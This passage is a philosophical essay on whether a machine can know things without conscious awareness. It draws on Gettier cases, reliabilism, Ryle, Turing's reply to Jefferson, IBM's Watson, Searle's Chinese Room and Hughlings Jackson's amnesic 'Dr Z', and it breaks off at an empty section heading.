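# Whether a machine can know something without the human sense of knowing

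## What it means to know something

People often say that a machine cannot really know anything because it is not aware of what it is doing, does not remember doing it and cannot explain how it did it. Whether they are right depends on whether knowledge requires this kind of awareness or only usually comes with it in humans.

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have worked mostly on propositional knowledge, which English speakers report with a that-clause, as in "Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician." Knowing Alyssa herself is a different kind of knowledge, and knowing how to ride a bicycle may be too. All of these differ from the sense of knowing, the conscious side of knowing, which includes a person's awareness of what she knows or does and her feeling of being right. Knowledge and the sense of knowing usually occur together in a healthy adult, so people seldom need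 to distinguish them in everyday talk.

### Justified true belief

Much of the twentieth-century debate set out from a definition in three parts. A person S knows a proposition p if and only if:

- p is true;
- S believes that p; and
- S has justification for believing that p.

The truth condition means that no one can know something false. Before the 2016 American election, many people felt sure that Hillary Clinton would win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) notes that most epistemologists would treat saying they "knew" it as exaggeration. The belief condition requires outright belief, which is close to commitment and stronger than thinking something likely. The justification condition is meant to rule out beliefs that are true only by luck. Someone who becomes convinced for no reason that a tossed coin will land tails does not know that it will,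 even if it does.

None of the three conditions mentions consciousness, though a variant by the British philosopher A. J. Ayer comes close, since it requires the knower to be sure of p and to have the right to be sure. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, by the American philosopher Edmund Gettier (1963), refutes Ayer's version and the others with two short fictional cases.

In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact the company will hire Smith, who also has ten coins in his pocket but doesn't know it. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good grounds for it. Yet he does not know it, because the coins that make it true are in his own pocket,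 while all his evidence concerns the coins in Jones's. Gettier's argument assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. Few philosophers have wanted to give up either assumption.

### Reliabilism

A lucky guess may fall short of knowledge because guessing rarely leads to the truth. Reliabilists drop the question of justification and hold that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say why she is right. The philosopher David Armstrong compared such a belief to a thermometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a good thermometer reliably indicates the temperature, and that, similarly, a belief not based on inference counts as knowledge if its properties guarantee its truth through laws of nature.

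Fred Dretske, an American philosopher who defended a view of this kind, wanted an account on which a frog, a rat or his dog could know things. If an animal inherited a perfectly reliable mechanism for forming beliefs and a disposition to act on them, Dretske could see no benefit to it in also having a justification for thinking that the mechanism works. He therefore saw no reason to require such a justification, beyond reliability, for knowledge.

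Reliability alone does not solve Gettier's problem, though. In a case that Alvin Goldman made famous, Henry drives through a county full of barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn there and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is reliable by any ordinary standard and his belief is true, but most people deny that he knows, since he would have been fooled almost anywhere else along that road. The case also shows that a process is reliable only relative to a range of situations. Henry's eyesight identifies barns well across the whole country but badly in that county.

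### Reasons within the knower's reach

Internalists about knowledge hold that a person knows something only if she has good enough reasons to believe it and could find those reasons by reflecting. Externalists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes the case of Norman, which the internalist Laurence BonJour published in 1980, as an early and influential objection to externalism. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but he has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expected readers to find Norman's belief unreasonable despite its reliable source, and to conclude that reliability is not enough.

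Externalists respond with examples of people who, like Norman, have no reasons to offer for their beliefs but seem to have a better claim to knowledge. Amia Srinivasan describes Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, who dines with a friend's family and leaves convinced that her friend's father is racist. He is, and she has picked up on subtle cues without noticing them, but when she goes over the evening she cannot find one remark that supports her belief. Another example is chicken-sexers, who sort male from female chicks with great accuracy and, at least as philosophers tell it, have no idea how they do it. If readers think Nour has knowledge but Norman does not, the strangeness of clairvoyance may partly explain the difference. The encyclopedia reports no consensus on whether knowledge requires justification or rational belief.

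Of these accounts, internalism comes nearest to making consciousness a condition of knowledge. Feldman and Conee's *Internalism Defended* uses the name "accessibilism" for the view that justification depends on things to which the person has some special access, and notes that BonJour describes this access as a "suitable awareness". Internalists usually don't require the person to be aware of these things at the time, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the key idea is that the person either is or can be aware of the basis of her knowledge. A present conscious state is necessary only if she must actually be aware of it. If possible awareness is enough, she needs only reasons that she could find by reflection, and a mathematician still has those while asleep. Reliabilists require neither actual nor possible awareness. Whether the bare definition of knowledge as justified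 true belief requires consciousness depends on one's account of belief and justification.

### Capacities, tendencies and skills

Gilbert Ryle thought that the search for a conscious state behind the verb "know" rested on a mistake. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he criticized a picture of the mind, which he traced to Descartes, in which words such as "knowing", "believing" and "hoping" name episodes in a private stream of consciousness. If that were so, Ryle argued, no teacher, critic or friend could ever be sure that a remark about another person's mind had any truth in it, because only that person could observe the stream. Yet teachers and examiners make such remarks all day, mostly get them right, and correct them when they are wrong. Ryle compared the mistake to that of a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is.

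Ryle explained knowing and believing as dispositions rather than hidden episodes. He classed "know" as a capacity verb, which says that someone can get something right, and "believe" as a tendency verb, which says what she is inclined to say and do without implying that she succeeds. If Ryle is right, a person might have the capacity without the tendency, and whether anyone ever knows without believing is now disputed. His view also suggests a performance test for knowledge, which counts correct actions or choices as evidence that someone knows.

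Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, explain that a thing's dispositional properties depend on how it can be expected to behave under a range of conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A vase is fragile even if it sits on a shelf for a century and never breaks. Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition, which is how likely it is to appear when the conditions are right, from its robustness, which is how wide the range of conditions is. A dog that always sits for its master but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition that is not robust. A tester who only hears the master give the order will overrate the dog, and an examiner who words every question the same way will make the same mistake. They also find that systems that learn by trial and reward have abilities in Ryle's sense, which come from practice and correction,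 while programs that follow fixed logical rules have only dispositions like the vase's.

Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that comes from his 1945 address to the Aristotelian Society. Dougherty writes in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* that the address started a discussion that is still going. Ryle denied that a person who acts skilfully must first consult a rule in thought. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly, and if doing it well required first consulting another rule, nobody could ever begin.

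The distinction between knowing how and knowing that fits common sense. In *Knowledge-How*, Brogaard (2012) imagines Tim, a philosophy professor who prepares for a skiing holiday by studying two manuals. He knows that beginners slow down with the snowplough and that the tips of the skis must be closer together than the tails. But when he arrives he cannot ski, and he learns how only after ten days with an instructor. Intellectualists still maintain that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. According to Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), a person knows how to do something if there is some way of doing it that she knows is a way for her to do it. They handle cases like Tim's by adding that she sometimes has to know this under a "practical guise", which Tim lacked until he had been on the slopes.

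Intellectualists and their opponents each have a counterexample to the other's view. In an example that Brogaard takes from two other intellectualists, the skater Irina Slutskaya knows exactly what one must do to perform a jump with five rotations, and so seems to know how, though she cannot do it. The counterexample to intellectualism is Jason, who mends a tap with the help of a manual that a parrot typed by accident while dancing on a typewriter. His belief about how to mend taps is right by sheer luck, so by Gettier's argument it is not knowledge, yet his neighbours seem correct to say that he knows how. Brogaard remains an intellectualist, but only by allowing some knowledge without justification and some without belief. This large concession leaves her view closer to Ryle's than the label "intellectualism" suggests.

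David Carr thought that skill requires a conscious purpose. His best example is a dancer who performs a piece of his own that happens, move for move, to spell out Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore. The dancer has the ability to signal the poem but does not know how to, and Carr's explanation is that he cannot make signalling it his purpose. *Consciousness, Context, and Know How* offers a better explanation. The dancer could intend to signal the "Elegy" and then perform the wrong dance. He lacks a dependable link between the movements and the occasions that call for that poem in semaphore. Such a link can exist without conscious intent, as it does in experts who have great difficulty stating the rules they work by.

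### Standing knowledge and present thoughts

A person who is asked what 7 + 5 makes and thinks "12" has the answer in mind at that moment. Philosophers call such a state occurrent or episodic. Dispositional knowledge is a standing capacity to get something right, whether or not the person is using it or thinking about it. *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (Rose and Schaffer, 2012) uses the sum to show that most knowledge must be dispositional. A normal adult has known that 7 + 5 = 12 continuously since early childhood, even while asleep, but has consciously judged it to be so only a few times. She would also immediately get right some simple sums she has never considered. If knowledge had to be episodic, she would know almost nothing, and nothing at all during dreamless sleep.

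The episodes may still be important. In *Towards a definition of belief* (1967), published when Ryle's influence was strong, Campbell wanted to allow for an episodic sense of "belief" alongside the dispositional one, and held that the episodic sense was more fundamental. His reason, as Rose and Schaffer summarise it, was that the dispositions that make up a belief include a tendency to respond to some situations with an episode of believing. A full description of the disposition must therefore mention the episode.

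This argument could bring consciousness back into the account of knowledge. Rose and Schaffer themselves describe a dispositional belief as information available to the mind for endorsement, and by endorsement they mean a conscious act. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002) revived Ryle's approach and explicitly included dispositions to have certain experiences alongside dispositions to act. On such a view, something that behaved exactly like a believer but never experienced anything would have only some of the usual dispositions. Campbell's argument does not settle whether those would be enough for belief. It shows that a conscious episode is one of the typical effects of human belief, but a philosopher can accept this and still doubt that every believer must be able to have such episodes.

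Philosophers also disagree about whether knowing, as opposed to believing, is ever an episode. John Cook Wilson, an Oxford philosopher of the generation before Ryle, thought it was. Longworth (2025), in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, explains that for Cook Wilson the basic form of knowing is "apprehending", a conscious occurrence, and that standing knowledge is the capacity for it. Aristotle had drawn a similar line between someone who has learned grammar and can think about it when he wishes and someone who is already doing so. In 1949 Ryle rejected the idea that knowing is an episode. He wrote that "know" signifies abilities to do things of many different kinds, and that philosophers had invented a special inner act to match the verb. Longworth points out that only four years earlier Ryle himself had written of "knowing" as something a reasoner does while reasoning, and he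 does not find Ryle's reasons for changing his mind compelling. The dispute remains open. Recognising a face in a crowd happens at a particular moment and looks like a good candidate for an episode of knowing, but a follower of Ryle can reply that at that moment the person is acquiring knowledge or using it.

Psychologists use the word "episodic" differently. In 1972 Endel Tulving gave the name "episodic memory" to a person's memory of events in her own past, as distinct from semantic memory, her store of general knowledge. He later tied episodic memory to an awareness of living through the event again. In the philosophers' sense, a person has episodic knowledge while she is thinking of something she knows, whether or not it concerns the past. Somebody who is thinking right now that 7 + 5 = 12 has episodic knowledge without needing to remember any event. Her memory of her tenth birthday is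 an episodic memory in Tulving's sense even during years when she never thinks of it.

### Knowing that one knows

Second-order knowledge is knowing that one knows something or has done something. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the logician Jaakko Hintikka defended the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Many philosophers now reject this principle, and externalists have an obvious reason to do so. If a reliable process is enough for knowledge, then knowing that one knows takes a second reliable process directed at the first. A frog that knows there is a fly in front of it presumably lacks this second process.

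In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argues, without relying on reliabilism, that a person can know something without knowing that she knows it. A woman judges the height of a distant tree by eye. She cannot tell heights apart to the inch, and she knows this. So for any number i, she knows that if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, then she does not know that it is not i inches tall. Suppose she knows that the tree is not i inches tall, and suppose that knowing something always implies knowing that one knows it. Then she also knows that she knows this, so she can deduce, and thereby come to know, that the tree is not i + 1 inches tall. She knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, so if she repeats this step often enough, she "knows" that the tree does not have the height it does have. Nobody can know a falsehood, so at least one assumption must be wrong, and Williamson rejects the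 one that knowing implies knowing that one knows. The debate remains open because one could instead deny that deduction always extends knowledge, though most people find that assumption harder to give up.

If Williamson is right, a report test, which relies on what a subject says about its own knowledge, memory or method, may miss knowledge the subject has. A sincere "I don't know" is primarily evidence about whether the subject knows that it knows, and only indirectly about whether it has the knowledge itself.

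### Why there is no agreed definition

Philosophers tried for decades to add a condition to the definition of knowledge that would exclude Gettier's cases. An early proposal required that the belief not be inferred from anything false, which rules out Smith's belief. But some cases involve no inference. A man sees a perfectly lifelike robot dog and believes that there is a dog in the field, and he is right only because a real dog is lying out of sight. Other philosophers required that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false, or that the belief could not easily have been false, but these conditions met counterexamples or were too vague to apply.

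In 1994 Linda Zagzebski explained why attempts to repair the definition of knowledge as justified true belief kept failing. If an added condition does not guarantee truth, someone can meet it and have a justified belief that is false. The case can then be changed so that the belief is true by luck. Suppose Mary, who has excellent eyesight, sees a man in the living room and believes he is her husband, but he is her husband's brother. If her husband is also in the room, out of her view, her belief that he is there is true. Mary now satisfies the whole definition but still does not know that he is there. The definition could explicitly exclude luck, but it would have to specify which kind. A person who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it is lucky to have learned what it teaches her, but she still knows it. It is hard to distinguish her luck from Mary's without appealing to the notion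 of knowledge that the definition was supposed to explain.

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asked what people need the concept of knowledge for. He proposed that they use it to pick out good informants, the ones they can trust on a given question. What an informant feels matters to someone who needs an answer only to the extent that it helps show whether the informant is reliable. Craig accepted that his account would conflict with some intuitions about cases. Philosophers disagree about how much this should count against it, and their disagreement is as much about method as about knowledge. If intuitions about imaginary cases are decisive, Craig's account has a serious problem. But Hilary Kornblith, who treats knowledge as a natural kind to be studied as scientists study other kinds, expects some of those intuitions to be wrong.

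The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* finds no consensus that any reply to Gettier has fully defined knowledge. Williamson concludes that trying to define it this way was misguided, because knowledge is more basic than the notions philosophers hoped to build it from. He thinks we can still say informative things about knowledge, including whether it requires any particular feature, and he argues that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it.

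## Writing a sonnet or winning a quiz without knowing it

On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at the University of Manchester, made an early demand that a machine should know what it has done. He was giving the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", at the Royal College of Surgeons of England. Engineers at his university were working on one of the first electronic computers, and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had recently likened such machines to the brain in his book *Cybernetics*. Jefferson said he would agree that "machine equals brain" only when a machine could compose a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by arranging symbols at random. It would have to "not only write it but know that it had written it". Gonçalves's *Can machines think?* quotes the passage as The Times printed it the next day, along with Jefferson's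 list of feelings that he said no mechanism could have, including pleasure at its successes, grief when its valves fuse and misery over its mistakes.

### Four demands in one

Jefferson demands that the machine write sonnets, be aware of writing while it writes, remember afterwards that it did so, and have feelings about it. A healthy human poet usually meets all four demands, so Jefferson had little reason to separate them. But someone or something could easily meet some and fail the others.

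Writing sonnets is a kind of knowing how, and computers now have at least the outward part of that ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that by 2022 large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) could write poems. A program that produces fourteen lines that scan and rhyme, on whatever subject a user names, has not arranged its symbols by chance. Jefferson considered only emotion and luck as causes of a sonnet, and left out selection by rules or by training.

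Memory and awareness can also occur separately. A program could write a sonnet and save a dated copy, and so keep a record that it wrote one, without anyone having reason to think it was aware of writing. A person could be aware of what she was writing and remember none of it the next day, and people do sometimes perform skilled work that they cannot later recall. Taken literally, Jefferson's phrase doesn't require memory. A poet who has forgotten writing a sonnet, but finds it in her own handwriting with her own crossings-out, knows that she wrote it because she can infer this from the evidence, as a stranger might.

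Feelings seem the least relevant of the four to knowing something. A writer of greeting-card verses may be bored by the work and take no pleasure or pride in it, yet she still knows what she has written. Someone else may weep over sonnets and be unable to write one. None of the main accounts of knowledge makes emotion a condition of knowing, though Jefferson may have been right that a mind like ours, or good poetry, needs it.

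That leaves awareness at the time of writing, which is probably what most people mean when they say that a machine doesn't know what it is doing. It is also the hardest of the four to check from outside.

### Turing's oral examination

Alan Turing, who had conceived the universal computing machine in 1936, was also at Manchester. When The Times asked him to reply to Jefferson, he said he did not see why a machine should not eventually compete with people in any field of the intellect. He included sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because a machine's sonnet "will be better appreciated by another machine". He gave a more considered answer the following year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which quoted Jefferson's demand and replied to it in three steps.

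Turing began by taking Jefferson's demand in its most extreme form. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. This is solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. Turing allowed that it might be the most logical view, but said that it would make it hard to exchange ideas, and that people normally adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks. He was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist, and expected him to accept a test by conversation instead.

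Turing then described such a test, the oral examination or viva voce, which examiners already use to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to Christmas, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Jefferson had dismissed the artificial signalling of feelings as "an easy contrivance". Turing took this to mean something like playing a recording of a person reading a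 sonnet, and he did not think Jefferson would say the same of a machine that kept up answers like these.

He conceded that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he doubted that anyone had to solve it before deciding whether a machine could do well in his test.

The argument from solipsism is weaker than the example. It concerns how we find out about other minds, so Jefferson could accept it and still hold that knowing consists in more than giving good answers. He could also point out that other people, unlike machines, have brains like ours and grew up as we did, so we have more to go on than their conversation. Still, Jefferson was much closer to Turing than to the solipsist. In the same oration he said that a mechanical tortoise like Grey Walter's might move convincingly enough to fool a credulous onlooker, but that another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing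 mate". So he expected whatever the machine lacked to show up in its behaviour eventually, and if it does, a long enough examination should reveal it.

But an oral examination can test only some of Jefferson's four demands. It is a good test of whether the examinee understands sonnets, and it also tests the ability to write them if the examiner asks for a new one on the spot. It does not show that the examinee remembers writing the sonnet being discussed. The line in Turing's example is the opening of Shakespeare's eighteenth sonnet, and any well-read person could answer those questions about it without having written it. To test memory, the examiner would have to ask which words the writer had tried and thrown out, and compare the answers with the drafts.

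Questions cannot directly test whether the examinee was aware while writing, because the examination takes place later. If she cannot say what it was like to write the poem, she may have been unaware or may have forgotten. If she gives a vivid account, she may have made it up from what she knows about writing poems. Feelings raise the same difficulty. Jefferson had already refused to accept outward signs of pleasure as evidence, because he asked for a machine that felt pleasure and did not "merely artificially signal" it. A language model trained on what poets have said about their work can produce suitable remarks about pleasure and grief whether or not it feels anything.

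Someone who has the ability can also fail the examination, because it tests what they can report about their choices. A poet who always finds the right word but can never say why it is right would do badly.

### Watson on Jeopardy!

The dispute moved from an imaginary machine to a real one in February 2011, when Watson, a question-answering system that David Ferrucci's team developed at IBM, played the American television quiz Jeopardy! against its two most successful champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Information Today's *IBM's Watson Defeats Humans in Jeopardy! Battle* (2011) reports that Watson won the $1 million prize in a match of two games over three episodes.

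Contestants on the show get a clue, race to press a buzzer and phrase their response as a question. Watson stored millions of documents, including all of Wikipedia. It analysed the wording of each clue, searched the documents for matching passages, ranked the possible answers and gave each a confidence level, which determined whether it buzzed. A display showed viewers its top three answers. Lieberman's *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* (2011) points out that this gave some insight into the range of things it was considering. Jennings thought the method sounded just like his own. In an essay quoted in *Watson's Mistakes* (Darwinian Conservatism, 2015), he wrote that the machine buzzes when it "feels" sure enough, and that he was convinced his own brain was doing "more or less the same thing".

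Watson's errors make the likeness less complete. One clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal on the parallel bars in 1904. Jennings guessed that he had only one hand. Watson answered "leg". Eyser had lost a leg, so Watson's answer named the right part of the body but left out that it was missing. Jennings got the fact wrong but still knew what would count as odd in a gymnast. In the final round, under the heading "U.S. Cities", Watson answered "Toronto", followed by a row of question marks. Many people took this as proof of its stupidity, but its confidence in Toronto was only 14 per cent, against 11 per cent for the correct answer, Chicago.

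These confidence levels served part of the function that the feeling of being right serves for a human contestant. They determined when Watson answered and when it stayed silent, and we can explain how they worked without supposing that Watson felt anything. They also matter to a reliabilist, who asks whether the process behind a belief is reliable. If Watson had answered "Chicago" at 11 per cent confidence, it would have been right by luck. An answer given at very high confidence would have a much better claim to be knowledge, provided that such answers were nearly always correct and that Watson had beliefs at all.

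The American philosopher John Searle denied that it had any. Soon after the match, the Wall Street Journal printed an article by him with the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", and the blog post *Just FYI* reproduces much of its argument. In the headline, what Watson did not know was that it had won, and presumably that it was playing. Searle argues that the symbols Watson handled meant nothing to it, from which it follows that it knew none of its answers either. A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. A contestant who thinks she is at a rehearsal may know every answer without knowing that she is winning, while someone in the audience may know who won without knowing any of the answers.

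### The Chinese Room

To show that Watson understood nothing, Searle relied on a thought experiment he had first published in 1980. He imagines himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in strings of symbols, he looks up what to do with them, and he passes other strings out. Unknown to him, the strings that come in are questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. His target is "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands language, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three lines:

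- If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
- Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
- Therefore strong AI is false.

The argument is about understanding, but it bears on knowledge because knowledge requires belief. Suppose Searle hands out a string of symbols that means "Chicago's largest airport is named after a war hero". Doing so doesn't give him a belief about Chicago, since he has no idea what the string means. At most he believes that these are the symbols the book tells him to send. However reliable the procedure is, it hasn't given him a belief about airports that a reliabilist could count as knowledge.

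Many critics accept this about the man but deny that it settles the matter. According to the systems reply, he is only one component of a larger system, like the central processor in a computer. The system also includes the instructions, the store of symbols and the paper on which he keeps track of his work, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do the work in his head, and leave the room to converse in Chinese outdoors. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese words meant.

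This answer assumes that if anyone understands what goes on inside a person's head, that person does. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most cricketers could not solve them. David Cole and Ned Block hold that memorising the program would give Searle something like a second personality that speaks only Chinese. Cole argues that if someone asked personal questions in Chinese, such as what the speaker had for breakfast, the replies would not draw on Searle's memories or opinions. If anybody understands the conversation, it is not Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is little evidence that nobody does. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that such a disembodied understanding could exist without affecting Searle's consciousness at all.

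Copeland and Cole are right that Searle's failure to understand does not prove that nothing in the room understands. But a defender of the systems reply still needs a reason to think something does, beyond the quality of the answers, which Searle has already granted. Cole's reasoning also applies less well to Watson than to the imaginary speaker of Chinese, because Watson answered quiz clues rather than holding a conversation in which a distinct character, with a past and opinions, might have appeared.

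Searle summed up his case against Watson as "Symbols are not meanings." A German reader raised a difficulty for this in a comment on the Language Log post *Could Watson parse a snowclone?* The reader knew that *Buche* is the German for a kind of deciduous tree, and that the English word is "beech", but could not recognize one. Most people would still say that the reader knows that beeches are deciduous. Another commenter replied that the German reader has plenty of other words with a much richer connection to things, and that Watson had none. Some of Searle's critics have proposed removing this difference, if it is the relevant one, by putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them.

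Even if the Chinese Room argument succeeds, it does not show that knowledge requires consciousness. Searle later described its conclusion in terms of consciousness, but according to the encyclopedia, the original argument does not directly support this change. Someone could hold that running a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. The man in the room is also conscious the whole time, yet he has no idea what the symbols mean.

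### Whether a record of the result would be enough

The charge that Watson did not know it was playing needs a different test, which a precursor of the Chinese Room helps to explain. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written out in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand. The operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the game exists. He reads a string of letters and numbers, follows the instructions and writes down another string. If the program is good, he may win without knowing it. More consciousness would not help him, because he is already awake, attentive and aware of what his hands are doing. He needs to be told that this is a game, that he is one of the players, and what the result was.

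Some of that information is easy to give a machine. Any quiz program that adjusts its bets to the state of the game must keep track of the scores. Suppose engineers had also given Watson a permanent record of the contestants' names, the final scores and the winner, and had let it consult that record when asked about the match. Whether Watson would then know it had won depends on what one thinks knowledge is.

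Ryle explained knowing as a capacity to get things right, so for a follower of his, whether the system knows it won depends on how much it can do with the file. A program that prints "I won" whenever someone types "Who won?" is no better than Turing's gramophone record. A system would have a far stronger claim to know it won if it could also give the margin, correct someone who thought Jennings had won, identify the "Watson" in the file as itself and take the result into account when planning a rematch. Knowledge doesn't begin at any particular number of such abilities, either in a machine or in a child learning what it means to win a game.

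None of this would have satisfied Searle. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes at length from his 2014 review, "What Your Computer Can't Know", which gives his reasons. When a person adds 2 and 2 to get 4, Searle wrote, the computation is real whatever anyone else thinks about it. A pocket calculator only goes through electrical states, which count as addition because some conscious being can interpret them that way. By this reasoning, Watson's file would be a record of a victory only for the people who read it. The machine would contain a pattern of charges and would no more know the score than the studio scoreboard did. Further files, or a program that reads the first file aloud, would only add patterns for people to interpret. Searle held that even unconscious rule-following makes sense only if it is in principle accessible to consciousness,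 so he could not treat the file as something that Watson knew without being aware of it.

New Savanna calls this a semantic quibble, and part of the complaint is fair. People decide to call a certain pattern of charges "the score", but the pattern's effects don't depend on that decision. If it makes the machine bet less in the next round, it would do so even if nobody were watching. Searle can answer that a thermostat's parts also cause things to happen, and that something can cause the right behaviour without being about anything.

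The philosopher John Haugeland, in a passage that Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality II* reprints, agreed that written sentences have only a borrowed meaning. Ink marks are about Santa Claus because people use them to express thoughts about him. But Haugeland suggested that this is because sentences never do anything with what they mean, rather than because they are artificial. They don't draw conclusions, pursue goals or care whether they are right, whereas a person relies on her beliefs to act and so must keep checking that they are true. If this is what makes the difference, a file that Watson merely stored would not amount to knowledge. But a machine that used its record of the match to guide its actions, and corrected the record when it found a mistake, might know that it had won.

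Searle thought that something other than a human brain could meet his standard. An artificial heart need not contain muscle, but it has to pump blood. Likewise, an artificial brain might use some other material as long as it produced consciousness. This is a condition on the machine that holds the record, so improving the record could not satisfy it. The poet who finds her forgotten sonnet also starts with only marks on paper. On Searle's view, she can learn from them what she did because she is conscious and understands them. Haugeland's suggestion would let any system fill her role as reader if it could use the marks and had something at stake in getting them right.

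## A doctor who did not remember his own diagnosis

*On a particular variety of epilepsy ("intellectual aura")* (1888), by the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, includes an account by a London physician with epilepsy, called "Dr Z", of one of his own attacks. A mother had brought him a young patient with a history of lung symptoms. Dr Z thought the patient looked ill and asked him to undress for a chest examination. While he waited, Dr Z felt a slight seizure coming on, took out his stethoscope and turned away a little to avoid conversation. The next thing he remembered was sitting at the writing table in the same room, speaking to someone else, after the patient had gone.

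An hour later Dr Z saw the patient in bed and read a note in which he himself had recorded a diagnosis of "pneumonia of the left base", an infection of the lower part of the left lung. He gathered from what people said that he had examined the patient, written the note and told the patient to go to bed at once. Out of curiosity he examined the patient again and reached the same diagnosis.

Dr Z was Arthur Thomas Myers, a physician at the Belgrave Hospital for Children. Some accounts call him "Alfred Thomas Meyers", but the date of his death supports the first name. Taylor and Marsh (1980), in *Hughlings Jackson's Dr Z*, report that Dr Z died of an overdose of the sedative chloral hydrate on 10 January 1894, the day Arthur Myers died. Jackson attended the post-mortem, which found a very small patch of softened tissue on the inner side of the left temporal lobe.

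### Unconscious or unremembered

Dr Z wrote that his second, conscious diagnosis was the same as "my unconscious,—or perhaps I should say, unremembered diagnosis". He was right to correct himself, because he could vouch only for not remembering the first one. "Unconscious" would mean that he was not aware of the patient's chest while he was listening to it, but he may have been fully aware and kept no memory of it. Either way, he would later have found the same gap in his memory.

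Jackson was less cautious. *A Case of Masked Epilepsy* quotes him writing in 1875 that everything patients do after epileptic fits, "from slight vagaries to homicidal actions", is automatic and "done unconsciously", and that they are therefore not responsible for it. He later distinguished three degrees of impaired consciousness. He said the patient "loses consciousness" at the second degree, which he identified by the patient's inability to recall anything of the attack afterwards. Yet Jackson also accepted that a doctor can observe only how a patient deals with his surroundings. He could not have learned what the patient had experienced from that behaviour or from the later amnesia.

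The damage to Dr Z's brain offers some support for the idea that he didn't remember the examination. Khalsa, Moore and Van Hoesen (2006), in *Hughlings Jackson and the role of the entorhinal cortex*, note that the case remains controversial because the descriptions of the damage were inadequate. They therefore describe a "Patient A", who had a similar form of epilepsy and a small lesion in the same place, affecting only the entorhinal cortex. This area supplies much of the input to the hippocampus, which people need to form lasting memories of events. A seizure that began there might have stopped Dr Z from forming a lasting memory of the examination without stopping him from hearing the patient's breathing. This mechanism is plausible, but we can't infer from it what he was aware of.

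### An argument against the demand for recall

Jefferson wanted a machine to know that it had written its sonnet. Suppose someone takes this as a demand for memory and applies it to doctors, so that a person knows medicine only if she can afterwards remember what she did with it. Dr Z's case then gives us an argument against the demand:

- If knowing medicine required remembering afterwards what one had done, Dr Z did not know medicine during the attack.
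- His diagnosis during the attack drew on his knowledge of medicine.
- Therefore knowing medicine does not require remembering afterwards what one has done.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Someone without training could have heard the same sounds through the stethoscope but would not have known that they meant pneumonia. Requiring recall would also make what a person knows now depend on what happens to her later. If a surgeon operated in the morning and a head injury that afternoon erased her memory of it, we would have to say that she didn't know surgery while she was operating.

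A critic may object that medical knowledge is dispositional, so Dr Z had it even while asleep. The critic may then ask whether he knew during the attack that this patient had pneumonia. He had not yet examined the chest when the attack began. He wrote the diagnosis down and sent the patient to bed because of it, which is good evidence that he believed it. If the diagnosis was true and he reached it by a reliable method, a reliabilist would say that he knew it and then forgot it. An internalist would ask whether he could have found his reasons by reflection at the time. He may well have been able to, and his inability to recall them an hour later doesn't show that he couldn't.

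But someone who says that a machine knows nothing because it isn't aware of what it is doing can accept all of this and add that Dr Z was probably aware of the patient throughout. The case is evidence that knowing something doesn't require recalling it later, but it doesn't show that knowing is possible without awareness.

### Conscious training and lucky agreement

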